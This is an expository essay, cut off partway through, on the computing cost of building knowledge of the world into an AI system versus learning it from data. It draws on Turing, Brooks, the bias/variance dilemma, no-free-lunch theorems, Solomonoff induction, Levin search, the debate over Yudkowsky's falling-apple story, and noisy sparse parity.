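# Building in knowledge of the world or learning it from data: the computing cost of each for a general intelligence

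## The argument and the terms it needs

Every agent, whether an animal, a robot or a computer program, acts in a world that has some order. Dropped things fall, hidden things stay where they were, and neighbouring patches of a picture usually belong to the same object. The shape of an agent's limbs, the layout of its nerves or the lines of its program may reflect that order from the start, or the agent may have to discover it by observation. Philosophers have long disagreed about which is true of humans. Nativists hold that much of the mind's knowledge is inborn, while empiricists hold that it comes from experience. Artificial intelligence adds the question of how much computation built-in knowledge saves. This question matters most for a general intelligence, a system able to learn and act competently over a very wide range of tasks, because nobody can list in advance everything such a system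 will meet.

The argument for building knowledge in runs as follows.

1. The world has regularities that matter for cognition.
2. Discovering those regularities from data costs computation.
3. An agent can carry them in its body, wiring or program at lower cost.
4. So an agent that carries them needs much less processing than one that must discover them.

Few researchers would deny the first three lines as written. But the conclusion contains the words "much less", and the lines above it contain no quantities.

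### What each step leaves open

A *regularity* is a stable pattern in the world that helps prediction or action. For example, objects usually stay where they are when hidden, so a person can find a cup that somebody pushed behind the cereal box. Premise 1 doesn't specify which patterns are stable enough to be worth encoding. Some hold only in certain places. A pedestrian raised in Paris looks left before stepping off the kerb, but this habit is dangerous in London, where the nearest traffic comes from the right.

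Premise 2 concerns *learned inference*, which means working out regularities from data during the agent's own training or lifetime. The extreme case is *learning from scratch*, where the learner starts with only a general learning rule and random or empty initial contents. Someone who learns a card game only by being told "won" or "lost" after each hand comes fairly close, though they already know what a card is. The premise does not specify how much computation it takes to discover a regularity. Some patterns show up in nearly every observation and may take almost no computation to find, while others may take a great deal.

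Premise 3 needs the idea of a *prior*, or inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses over others before it has seen the data. For example, a person who finds the pavement wet in the morning thinks of rain before a burst water main. An *embodied prior* is one built into an agent's body, senses or innate wiring rather than learned. For example, the soft pad of a fingertip spreads around the handle of a cup, so the brain doesn't need to compute the right pressure at each point of the skin.

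Two kinds of prior recur in the research. *Equivariance* is a built-in guarantee that transforming the input transforms the output in the matching way. If an equivariant program traces the outline of a cup in a photograph, and someone rotates the photograph a quarter turn, the traced outline rotates a quarter turn too. *Core knowledge* is the hypothesis that infants start with knowledge of objects, agents, number and space. On that hypothesis, a baby who stares when a toy fails to reappear from behind a cloth expected the toy to still exist, and did not have to learn this expectation first.

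But lower cost for whom? Evolution, an engineer or an earlier training run had to find the prior before any agent could carry it. *Amortisation* means paying once for a piece of knowledge and spreading that cost over every later use or every later agent, as a carpenter spends a morning making a template and then cuts a hundred identical chair legs with it. Suppose finding a prior costs P, carrying it costs each agent c, and learning the same thing costs each agent L. For n agents the built-in route costs P + nc and the learned route costs nL, so building in is cheaper only when

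$$n > \frac{P}{L - c}$$

With P = 1,000, L = 12 and c = 2, the prior has saved as much computation as it took to build once 100 agents have used it. For a single agent, building the prior takes far more computation than it saves, unless someone else has already built it.

The conclusion also does not follow directly from premise 3. If working out regularities accounts for a fifth of everything an agent ever computes, then perfect built-in knowledge saves at most a fifth, since the agent still has to see, plan and move. "Much less processing" follows only if working out regularities makes up most of the total.

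The computation saved by a built-in prior may not last as systems grow. Researchers track this with *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to past results that predict how a model's error will fall as computation, data or model size increases. If a system with a built-in prior starts with fewer errors but improves more slowly than a system without one, the second system eventually overtakes it, and from then on the prior is a handicap. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued in a well-known essay that hand-built knowledge usually becomes a handicap in this way.

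### Data, training and acting

"Cost" in this argument can mean three things, and a prior may lower one of them while leaving another alone or even raising it.

*Data cost* is the number of observations needed to settle a question. For someone looking for the salt among ten unlabelled jars, it is the number of jars they must taste. *Computing cost* is the number of elementary operations needed to find the answer in those observations. A sudoku's printed grid contains all the information needed to solve it, so the only remaining cost is computing. The computing cost of training is usually measured in *FLOPs*. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as adding two prices. Computing cost divides into the operations a system performs while it learns and those it performs each time it acts.

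Neural networks make the division concrete. A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed curve before sending it on. The pixels of a picture go in at one end, and at the other end come out, say, ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The weights start out random, so the first scores are worthless. Training compares the scores with the right answer and reduces the mismatch to a single number, the loss. Calculus then gives a slope for every weight, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. *Gradient descent* moves each weight w a small step against its slope,

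$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial \text{Loss}}{\partial w}$$

where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this with more examples, often millions of times. A walker in fog who always steps downhill follows the same procedure. Backpropagation, a term that turns up constantly, is the method for obtaining all the slopes in one sweep from the output back to the input.

In a plain network, where each weight acts once per input, each use takes about two FLOPs per weight (a multiplication and an addition), and finding the slopes adds roughly four more. A network with a million weights therefore takes about two million FLOPs to classify a picture and about six million each time it learns from one. If it trains on 10,000 pictures and makes a hundred passes through them, training takes about 6 × 10¹² FLOPs, as much as three million later uses. A prior that halved the number of pictures would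 also halve the training computation, if the number of passes stayed the same, but would not change the computation needed for each later use.

### Learning machinery and content

People who agree that something must be innate often mean different things. Innate learning machinery is whatever lets an agent learn, such as a memory, a rule for changing connections after a mistake, or a tendency to watch things that move. Innate content is an assumption about the world, such as the expectation that objects persist out of sight. On a new phone, the keyboard's ability to learn its owner's vocabulary is machinery, and the preinstalled dictionary is content.

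The core knowledge hypothesis is a claim about content. A learner that starts from scratch has no built-in content, but it needs machinery, and any machinery favours some hypotheses over others, so it still has a prior. Equivariance is hard to classify as either content or machinery, because it is a property of how a network computes but also amounts to a claim about the world, such as that a cup on its side is still a cup. The distinction matters when counting computation because general machinery can offset the computation it uses through savings on every task the agent faces, whereas content can do so only where it is true and relevant.

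### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing described both options before a working example of either existed. In *Intelligent machinery*, Turing (1948) described "unorganised machines", some of them networks of simple units connected at random, and suggested that a human infant's cortex is one. Rewards and punishments would then organise it. He worked through one such training on paper, until the machine's organisation resembled that of the ACE, the electronic computer he had designed.

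Two years later, Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave a reason based on the labour of programming. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to hold a conversation. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years to write that much, even if they discarded nothing. He proposed writing a program for a child's mind instead, then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and the less mechanism it had, the easier it would be to program.

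Turing's child machine would still take work to design and educate. He assumed that its education would take about as much work as a human child's, and he did not expect the first design to be a good one. The experimenter would have to try one design after another, a process Turing compared to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause need not wait for a lucky mutation. His plan therefore includes the work of searching for the prior as well as the work of education. Turing also noted that if the pupil is taught only by reward and punishment, the information it receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child would have to take many punishments to learn a poem that way, so he wanted a language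 for giving orders as well.

Turing stayed undecided about how much to build in. The child machine might be as simple as possible, or it might start with a complete system of logical inference and a store full of definitions and propositions. He also remarked that mechanism and writing were almost synonymous for his purposes, which makes the distinction between machinery and content less sharp than his comparison of the child brain to a notebook suggests.

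Turing also considered giving the machine a body. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in his 2011 essay *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* that Turing's 1948 report described a machine with cameras, microphones, wheels and handling gear. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but set it aside as too slow and impractical. He proposed working on chess, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics instead, and Brooks says much of early artificial intelligence followed that list.

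### Brooks and the world as its own model

Brooks took up the option that Turing had dropped. Most robot builders of the 1980s had their robots make an internal description of the room, reason over it, and only then move. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, objected that the world is "its own best model" because it is always up to date and complete, though a robot must sense the right things often enough to use it this way. He also argued from evolution, in which sensing and moving took far longer to develop than language or expertise.

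His robots show how this affects the computation needed to act. Herbert, which collected empty soda cans from desks, used separate routines for finding cans and moving the arm, and these exchanged no messages. The can finder drove the robot until the arm faced a can. The arm routines monitored the wheels and began to reach when the wheels had stopped. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, chased moving objects at a short distance, and their whole program fitted on a chip of 256 logic gates. Brooks's group hand-tuned each car's four one-bit infrared sensors to fire at a set distance, so the sensors detected whether something was too close without the program having to compute it.

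That is very little processing, and it is evidence for the argument as far as acting goes. It is not evidence about training, because the cars did not train. People designed the behaviours and tuned the sensors, and the count of 256 gates leaves out their labour. The cars also did very little. Brooks listed as unsolved how to make more than about a dozen such behaviours cooperate and how to automate the building of new ones, and a general intelligence would presumably need both.

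Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, based his approach on situatedness (dealing with the actual surroundings rather than a description of them) and embodiment. Oren Etzioni's reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, granted that researchers might want to study complete agents in real environments but denied that this required robots, since an operating system or a database is also a real environment. Similarly, a program's priors can fit the regularities of its surroundings even if the program has no body.

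Some researchers still argue for giving AI systems bodies, even after the rise of large language models (networks trained to continue text). *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) argues for agents that learn by acting, and suggests that today's large pretrained networks could serve as their foundation, much as newborns start with inherent priors. The networks' priors are themselves learned, so they still require computation, but in an earlier training run.

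### Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat on hard perceptual tasks

The statistical form of the argument came from Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. Take a learner that receives a training set D and produces a predictor f(x; D), and let E[y | x] be the best possible prediction for input x. Averaged over all the training sets of a given size that the learner might have received, its squared error splits in two:

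$$E_D\big[(f(x;D)-E[y|x])^2\big] = \big(E_D[f(x;D)]-E[y|x]\big)^2 + E_D\big[(f(x;D)-E_D[f(x;D)])^2\big]$$

The first term is the squared bias, the square of the error in the learner's average answer across training sets. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams heavy has bias. The second term is the variance, which measures how much the learner's answer changes from one training set to another. A scale has variance if its reading changes each time it weighs the same object. A learner with few built-in assumptions can fit almost anything, so its bias is low, but its answer depends heavily on which examples it saw, and it needs more examples to reduce that dependence. Strong assumptions reduce the variance without more examples, but they add bias if they are wrong.

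Many assumption-free methods reach the right answer in the limit of infinite data, but Geman and colleagues argued that for hard perceptual tasks a large enough training set "exists only in theory". Even a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels has about 10⁷⁷ possible versions, and no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of them. The learner has to extrapolate, and without built-in expectations there is no reason to expect it to extrapolate correctly. They proposed prewiring the important generalisations.

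They tested this on handwritten numerals of that size. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new picture by a vote among the stored pictures most similar to it, so its accuracy depends on how similarity is measured. With the simplest measure, a count of the pixels that differ, the classifier's best result was almost identical to that of a network trained by backpropagation. They then used a measure of how far one numeral must be bent to match the other, not counting any sideways shift. Performance improved significantly, although the learning rule was the same and only the prior had changed. Finding the best way to bend one picture into another takes more arithmetic than counting unequal pixels, so the classifier made better use of its examples but needed more computation for each comparison.

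This is why their paper supports premise 2 only indirectly. It is about how much data learning needs, and they stress that faster or more parallel hardware does not help with a shortage of examples. They mention the computational difficulty of finding good weights only in parentheses. They also concede that some problems need little built-in structure. At General Motors, a general-purpose method, with some adjustments by the statistician, used 470 examples of engine castings described by 80 variables to find settings that cut the scrap rate by over 75 percent. But the engineers only wanted a safe region to work in, and did not have to predict what would happen outside it.

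The paper's strongest conclusion, that learning to recognise objects in real scenes from examples is infeasible for all practical purposes, has not held up well. Networks trained on enormous image collections now do it routinely, though how much they owe to structure that engineers built in is still disputed. The paper's remarks on the drawbacks of building in knowledge have held up better. Geman and colleagues observed that designing the right bias often amounts to solving the problem, and called this design task formidable. They also noted a drawback for the user, which is that a machine with a fully prewired, orientation-free representation of objects would have little left to learn except names and could not tell an upside-down cup from an upright one.

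### What the evidence has to settle

None of these authors measured everything a prior saves. Brooks counted logic gates in machines that did not learn, Geman and colleagues were concerned with examples, and Turing estimated programmers' time. To reach the argument's conclusion from their work, one would need to know how many observations and operations a given prior saves on a given task, and whether it saves them in training, in acting or in both. One would also need to know whether the gap between systems with and without the prior widens, holds or closes as both grow, and which regularities a learner can easily pick up from ordinary experience and which it cannot learn however much it sees. Where a prior does help, one would need to know whether the benefit comes from its content or only from better machinery for learning, how much work it took to find the prior, and how many agents that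 work can be divided among.

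## What data can and cannot settle, even with unlimited computing

With unlimited computing, an agent could use a built-in prior only to reduce the number of observations it needs. No real agent has unlimited computing, but assuming it does helps to separate the need for data from the need for computing, because anything the agent still cannot work out must come from more data or from its prior.

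### The no-free-lunch theorem

Three switches control a staircase lamp. Each switch is up or down, so there are 2³ = 8 settings, and at each setting the lamp is either on or off. The electrician could therefore have chosen any of 2⁸ = 256 wirings, which mathematicians call the Boolean functions of three bits. Suppose someone has tried five settings and found the lamp on exactly when the first switch was up. Those results don't determine whether the lamp will be on at the other three settings.

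Eight wirings fit the five observations, since the lamp can be on or off at each of the three untried settings. At any one of those settings, four of the eight wirings turn the lamp on and four don't. A learner that expects the first switch to keep controlling the lamp is right about all three settings under one wiring, two settings under three wirings, one setting under another three, and none under the last. Across the eight wirings, it averages one and a half right answers out of three. A learner that always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far has the same average, and so does tossing a coin.

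Data alone cannot favor one answer over another at an input the learner has not seen. This is the *no-free-lunch theorem*, whose best-known version David Wolpert published in 1996. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a simple form of it by counting. With n possible inputs, k possible answers and m inputs already seen, k^(n−m) functions fit the data, and exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each answer at any unseen input. More computation does not help, because all of these functions agree with everything the learner has seen.

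A prior lets the learner choose among wirings that fit the data equally well. Suppose the learner assumes that just one of the three switches controls the lamp, but doesn't know whether up or down turns it on. That leaves six possible wirings, and three trials are enough to identify one of them: all switches down, only the first up, and only the second up. Without the assumption, the learner has to try all eight settings. But suppose the lamp actually comes on only when the first two switches are both up. It stays dark in all three trials, so the learner concludes that the third switch controls it and is wrong about four of the five untried settings, whereas random guessing would be wrong about half of them on average. Across all 256 possible wirings, the assumption's gains and losses in accuracy cancel out.

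An agent may inherit its prior or learn it from earlier tasks, but the process that produced it also began with a prior. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to a learner that has completely solved many problems and wants to predict what the next one will be like. Without some prior about how problems resemble each other, every function is still equally likely. Their example for evolution is a population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule that turns any number from 0 to 18 into another. Each day, the creatures that give a wrong answer die. If every possible rule was equally common at the start, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution avoided this because molecules form simple computing devices more readily than complicated ones.

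### Why the theorem does not call for a rich prior

The theorem gives every possible world the same weight, and almost all possible worlds are noise. It therefore doesn't support giving each problem its own specialised learner, although people often cite it as a reason to do so.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs some data. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program prints them. But there are far fewer short programs than long strings, so at most about one string in a million can be output by a program 21 or more bits shorter than the string. If all possible datasets were equally likely, nearly every dataset would be incompressible and no learner could predict any of it. But Goldblum and colleagues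 compressed the labels of various real tables and image collections well below the size that random labels would need.

One modest assumption, that data with short descriptions are more likely, might therefore serve many different tasks. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. They converted tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into pictures, with each column as a pixel. The networks' main built-in assumption, that neighbouring pixels are related, was false for these pictures. The networks still predicted well, and a guarantee based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy. The experiment suggests that the wrong assumption did little harm, though it doesn't measure how many fewer examples the networks would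 have needed with a right one.

They also tested untrained copies of the language model GPT-2, with random weights. When these copies generated strings of ten binary symbols, they produced simple repeating strings far more often than coin tosses would. So the prior of a network that learns from scratch already favours simplicity.

Choosing a prior from a list also takes little data, because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone compared 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples, the winner's accuracy on those examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy, with a probability above 99 percent. A useful structure can also be short, and one near state-of-the-art vision network fits into 280 characters of code. But Goldblum and colleagues call their procedure impractical, because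 training 100 million models would take too much computation.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorem should have no bearing on debates about how much to build in, whereas Ebtekar and colleagues start from it. The two positions are compatible because the actual world is plainly not a uniform random draw from all possible worlds, but a learner that relies on this fact is already using a prior.

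### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, used the preference for short descriptions to develop a general method of prediction. Given unlimited computation, his method, *Solomonoff induction*, predicts the next item in any sequence.

With unlimited computing, one way to predict data starts with choosing a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Its programs are strings of binary digits, written so that no program is the beginning of another. Each program of length ℓ gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each digit. The predictor runs all the programs and discards any whose output disagrees with the data. The probability that the next digit is 1 is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that output 1 next.

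Suppose the data so far are 0, 1, 0 and only two programs fit them. One alternates forever and is 5 bits long, so its weight is 1/32. The other prints 0, 1, 0 and then only zeros, and is 8 bits long, so its weight is 1/256. The predictor gives a probability of 8/9 that the next digit is 1. If the next digit is 0 instead, the first program is ruled out and the predictor uses only the second.

A program may also output probabilities instead of definite digits. If hypothesis i has a program of length ℓᵢ and gives the data x the probability μᵢ(x), the mixture gives them the probability

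$$\xi(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell_i}\,\mu_i(x)$$

To measure its errors, let the predictor lose −log₂ p bits whenever it gave probability p to the digit that then appears. It loses one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for a probability of 1/1024. Over a whole sequence its losses add up to −log₂ ξ(x). No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term, and therefore

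$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu_i(x) + \ell_i$$

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives this short proof for mixtures with any set of weights. It means that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most the length of that hypothesis's program, however long the sequence. If the world runs on a deterministic program of 1,000 bits, the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits in total, so it can give the correct digit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times.

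The same inequality limits how much built-in knowledge can help when computation is unlimited. An agent with a rich prior is a program. If that program is a million bits long, the agent can beat the Solomonoff predictor by at most a million bits in total. Its advantage may be large early on, but it cannot keep growing.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because no general procedure can determine whether a program that has not yet printed its next digit will eventually print it or run forever without doing so. Methods that ration running time, such as Levin search, avoid this problem but lack Solomonoff induction's full guarantee.

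Sterkenburg uses an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that, for every predictor a computer can run, there are regular patterns it will never learn. Given any such predictor, a program can generate a binary sequence by running the predictor and always choosing a digit to which it gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is regular because a program can produce it, yet the predictor loses at least one bit at every step and never learns the pattern.

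### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A recipe can be as short as "make a white sauce" if the cook knows how, but must be much longer if the cook doesn't. Solomonoff's weights likewise depend on which universal machine is chosen as the reference.

Let U and V be two universal machines. V can run any program written for U if the program is preceded by an interpreter of some fixed length, c bits. So a hypothesis with a program of length ℓ on U has one of length at most ℓ + c on V, and the bound on total loss rises by at most c bits. Because c depends on the two machines and not on the data, people say that the choice of machine changes the bound by at most a constant. If c is 100,000, then over a billion observed digits it adds at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per digit.

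Over the first thousand digits, though, the same constant can determine the predictions. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) contrasts a "natural" machine with a "gruesome" one. The shortest program that continues a row of zeros prints more zeros on the natural machine but switches to ones on the gruesome machine. Nothing in Solomonoff's theory favours the natural machine, so the theory alone gives no reason to expect another zero. In *Universal Learning Theory*, Hutter (2011) accepts that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter.

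*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) proposes putting prior knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the data. The combined sequence is then so long that the choice of machine hardly affects the prediction. This works only because the predictor starts with prior knowledge.

The choice of machine is therefore a way of building in knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues define simplicity relative to an "information vantage point", meaning everything an agent already has access to. Sending someone the text of *Hamlet* may require sending the whole play. If the recipient has an internet connection, one line of code that downloads it is enough, and if they know the play by heart, so are the words "Text of Hamlet". Similarly, an agent whose wiring already represents lasting objects can describe a scene as "the cup is behind the cereal box",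 while an agent without that wiring must first define what a lasting object is.

Ebtekar and colleagues see evidence that today's leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg doubts that this means much, because any method a computer can run counts as an approximation for some choice of machine. Advice to imitate Solomonoff induction therefore doesn't specify which prior to use, and he thinks researchers would do better to examine the assumptions their learners actually make. This objection seems right for small amounts of data, where the choice of machine matters most.

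### Three frames of a falling apple

A well-known dispute on internet forums concerns this case of very little data and unlimited thought. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, imagines a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's, watching through a webcam as an apple falls. It is Bayesian, meaning that it assigns probabilities to hypotheses and revises them by the rules of probability. By the third frame, he claims, it would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but it would be under direct consideration. The first frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

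Yudkowsky makes the claim within a story about how much people could learn from little data. Stars flicker in a pattern that encodes a sequence of pictures, each about four million bits long, with ten years between them. A civilisation of very clever humans works out most of the physics of the senders' universe from the first three. Yudkowsky accepts that one new bit cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it is uncorrelated. But he says these limits lie far beyond anything humans do, and he uses Solomonoff induction as the measure of what is possible.

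Counting bits does not refute him. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits, while one reader in the later discussion guessed that general relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte of code, or about 8,000 bits. His claim depends on whether any of the frame's bits bear on gravity.

In April 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a reply. On titotal's reading, the claim is that three frames would make Newtonian gravity highly probable, and that one frame each of the apple and the grass would make general relativity fairly probable. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, as titotal partly acknowledges, but titotal has a good reason for reading it this way, because someone can write down an equation by idly playing with symbols without deducing it from the data.

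titotal grants that the first frames would reveal a lot, perhaps including the existence of solid objects in three dimensions and the fact that they accelerate. After that, each new frame adds less. Two falling apples speed up together and do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. The actual pull between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a light breeze pushes billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction, the observer has to suppose an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. (Einstein's own route to general relativity began from the difficulty of telling gravity and acceleration apart, so the spaceship is not such a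 bad clue.) titotal then reveals that the two pictures in the essay are computer graphics, made with no law of gravity at all.

In the discussion that followed, one reader raised an objection based on program length. A hypothesis that predicts pixels needs more than a law of physics. It also has to say that there is a camera, that the camera is near the surface of a planet, and that the planet has apples. Its full length is roughly

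$$\ell = \ell(\text{law}) + \ell(\text{link from law to pixels}) + \ell(\text{details left over})$$

and the reader thought the second term was much larger than the first. Since Solomonoff's weights penalise every bit equally, the predictor might prefer a more complicated law that needs a simpler link. Another reader replied that the link might fit into about a megabyte, and that a video of the apple in a forest would contain enough data to pay for it. Neither had a measurement, and a gigabyte of video, the amount this defender found plausible, is a good deal more than three frames.

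Other readers defended Yudkowsky's choice of theory. They said that Einstein's equations are short and that a mind familiar with curved geometry might find them as natural as Newton's law. One added that titotal was confusing the length of a law with the work of simulating it, which is a fair point because Solomonoff's weights do not depend on running time. titotal answered that relativity looked natural to Einstein because he already knew the laws of electromagnetism, which three frames of an apple do not supply. The defender did not insist on the three-frame claim. Some readers hoped that electromagnetism could be inferred from shadows and the coloured fringes that a lens produces, but titotal pointed out that a webcam records only three colour values per pixel, too few to reconstruct a spectrum.

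Much of the dispute over whether three frames of a falling apple could bring general relativity under consideration depends on what "under consideration" means. In Solomonoff induction, every theory that a program can express has some weight before the first frame arrives. If any weight counts as consideration, the claim is true, but it would be true without the frames. If consideration requires a non-negligible weight, general relativity could fall far short. When a rival fits the frames equally well with a program 300 bits shorter, general relativity has only 2^(−300) of the rival's weight, or less than 10^(−90). The frames cannot reverse this, because Newton's and Einstein's predictions for the apple differ by far less than the width of a pixel. Any advantage one theory has over the other after three frames therefore comes from the choice of reference machine.

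### What follows from data and what an agent can work out

Even if the three frames did contain the answer, someone would still have to find it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, makes this argument, partly in response to the apple debate. It distinguishes the "maximum inference", which is everything that follows from the data, from the much smaller part that an agent can reach in practice.

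Some answers aren't in the data. If a man says that he has three siblings and that the first is male and the second female, no amount of intelligence can determine the sex of the third. Other answers follow from the data, as a sudoku's solution follows from its clues, but can take too long to compute. Checking every route through 200 cities to find the shortest would take longer than the universe will last. Mathematics is the purest case, because a proof needs no observations but can still take centuries to find. The computer scientist grants, for the sake of argument, that the apple pictures determine the law of gravity, but doubts that any superintelligence could derive the law from them.

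The essay argues that inference happens in steps, each using results from earlier ones. A child learns to add, then to multiply by repeated addition, then memorises the tables and uses them to multiply long numbers. An agent can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it already has. The essay counts inductive biases as built-in knowledge, so a superintelligence that started with exactly the right ones for discovering gravity would already have knowledge that had to come from somewhere. In a supporting thought experiment, someone fills a large network with random weights and, by extraordinary luck, hits on the exact weights of a fully trained one. Nobody would say that this network had learned anything, but it would contain the same knowledge.

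This supports the premise that discovery takes computation, but gives no figure for how much. The essay says that training an intelligent system must be slow but never defines "slow", though a footnote says that, given the right data, the work of discovering gravity might grow only in proportion to the amount of data. In the comments, one reader pointed out that there are also limits to how fast anything can multiply numbers, yet a ZX81, a cheap home computer from 1981, would still multiply faster than all of humanity. Others noted that approximate answers are often good enough. This is true of the route problem, where quick methods find routes close to the shortest one.

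Another reader asked how much knowledge needs to be built in. Human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, so if nearly all inborn knowledge passes through it, an AI system might need no more than that to learn as quickly as a toddler. The computer scientist was surprised by the figure but replied that DNA is highly compressed, and that the complex process of turning it into a brain may contain additional information. A second commenter similarly noted that a cell needs working machinery before it can read any DNA. Neither of them estimated how much information this adds. The gigabyte figure also measures only the length of the sequence evolution produced, and even a short sequence can take a very long search to find.

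## The computing cost of finding structure that the data contain

The number 8,633 is the product of two primes, and the number alone determines which two. But a person who tries the primes in order, starting with 2, finds a factor only on the twenty-fourth attempt, with 89. If they already know that the smaller factor ends in 9 and try only those primes, they find it on the fifth attempt, which saves about four-fifths of the work.

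A prior can therefore save computation even when it saves no data. The saving depends on how long the search would otherwise take, and a search can become far longer while needing hardly any more data.

### Levin search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search method for any problem whose answers are quick to check. Like Solomonoff induction, it favours short programs, but it also limits their running time. The search proceeds in rounds. In round i, it runs every program of length ℓ ≤ i bits for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so each extra bit halves a program's time. Because no program is the beginning of another, the whole round takes at most 2^i steps. The search stops when a program prints an answer that passes the check.

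Suppose a program of length ℓ finds the answer in t steps. It gets enough time in the first round for which 2^(i−ℓ) is at least t, and all the rounds up to that point together take fewer than

$$4 \cdot 2^{\ell} \cdot t$$

steps, apart from the time spent checking answers.

If the searcher knows b bits of that program in advance, it can skip every program that doesn't match them. That leaves ℓ − b bits to find, so the bound falls to 4 · 2^(ℓ−b) · t. Each correct bit halves the bound, and 20 bits cut it about a millionfold. For a 40-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, a search of 2^40 × 1,000 steps takes nearly 13 days at a billion steps per second. With 20 of the bits known in advance, it takes about a second.

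The saving is "up to" 2^b because, without the advice, the search might have found another program that solves the problem sooner. Advice about the program's code does not shorten t, the time the program takes to run once found. Wrong advice removes the right program from the search. A search can guard against this by spending half its time following the advice and half ignoring it, which at worst doubles the total time.

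Levin search needs no built-in knowledge, and it takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest program for the problem, however large the problem grows. But that factor is about 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the fastest program in bits. For a program of 1,000 bits the factor is roughly 10^301, which is too large for the guarantee to be of any practical use.

### Six switches among a thousand

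A smaller problem, the staircase lamp again but with a thousand switches, allows an exact count. Flipping any one of six switches always changes the lamp, so the lamp is on when an odd number of the six are up. The other 994 do nothing. An observer has to find the six from records that each show the switches in random positions and the state of the lamp. One record in ten gives the wrong state for the lamp.

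Computer scientists call this *noisy sparse parity*. "Parity" means that the result depends only on whether the number of switches turned on is odd or even, and "sparse" means that only k of the n switches affect it. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) uses sparse parity as a standard case of a problem that needs little data but a great deal of computation. The possible answers are the $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose k switches from n, so the observer has to learn $\log_2 \binom{n}{k}$ bits.

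| | k = 3 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate sets among 1,000 switches | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Bits to learn | about 27 | about 50 |
| Fewest records that could contain them, with one in ten wrong | about 51 | about 95 |
| Checks needed to test every set on 200 records | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Time at a billion checks per second | 33 seconds | nearly 9 years |

Going from three switches to six less than doubles the information needed to identify them, but makes the brute-force search about eight million times longer. Brute force works because the right set predicts the recorded lamp nine times in ten, while any other set predicts it five times in ten. This also makes the problem hard, because a guess with five of the six right switches does no better than a guess with none. The missing switch is up or down at random, which makes the prediction no better than chance, so the search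 gets no sign that a guess is close.

An agent whose wiring already picks out the six switches needs neither the search nor the records. Partial knowledge helps almost as much. If the agent knows only that all six are among the first hundred switches, 1.2 × 10⁹ sets remain, and testing them takes four minutes. This knowledge provides about 20 bits of information and cuts the search about a millionfold, as in Levin's case. A body or a network can easily embody it, since it amounts to looking nearby.

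### Shortcuts through the search

If none of the records are wrong, the problem takes little computation. Let wᵢ be 1 if switch i matters and 0 if it does not. Each record then gives an equation for whether the sum of the wᵢ for the switches that are up is odd or even. Slightly more than a thousand records give enough equations to solve for all thousand unknowns by Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to cancel unknowns. This takes on the order of n³ steps, here about a billion, whether three switches matter or six hundred.

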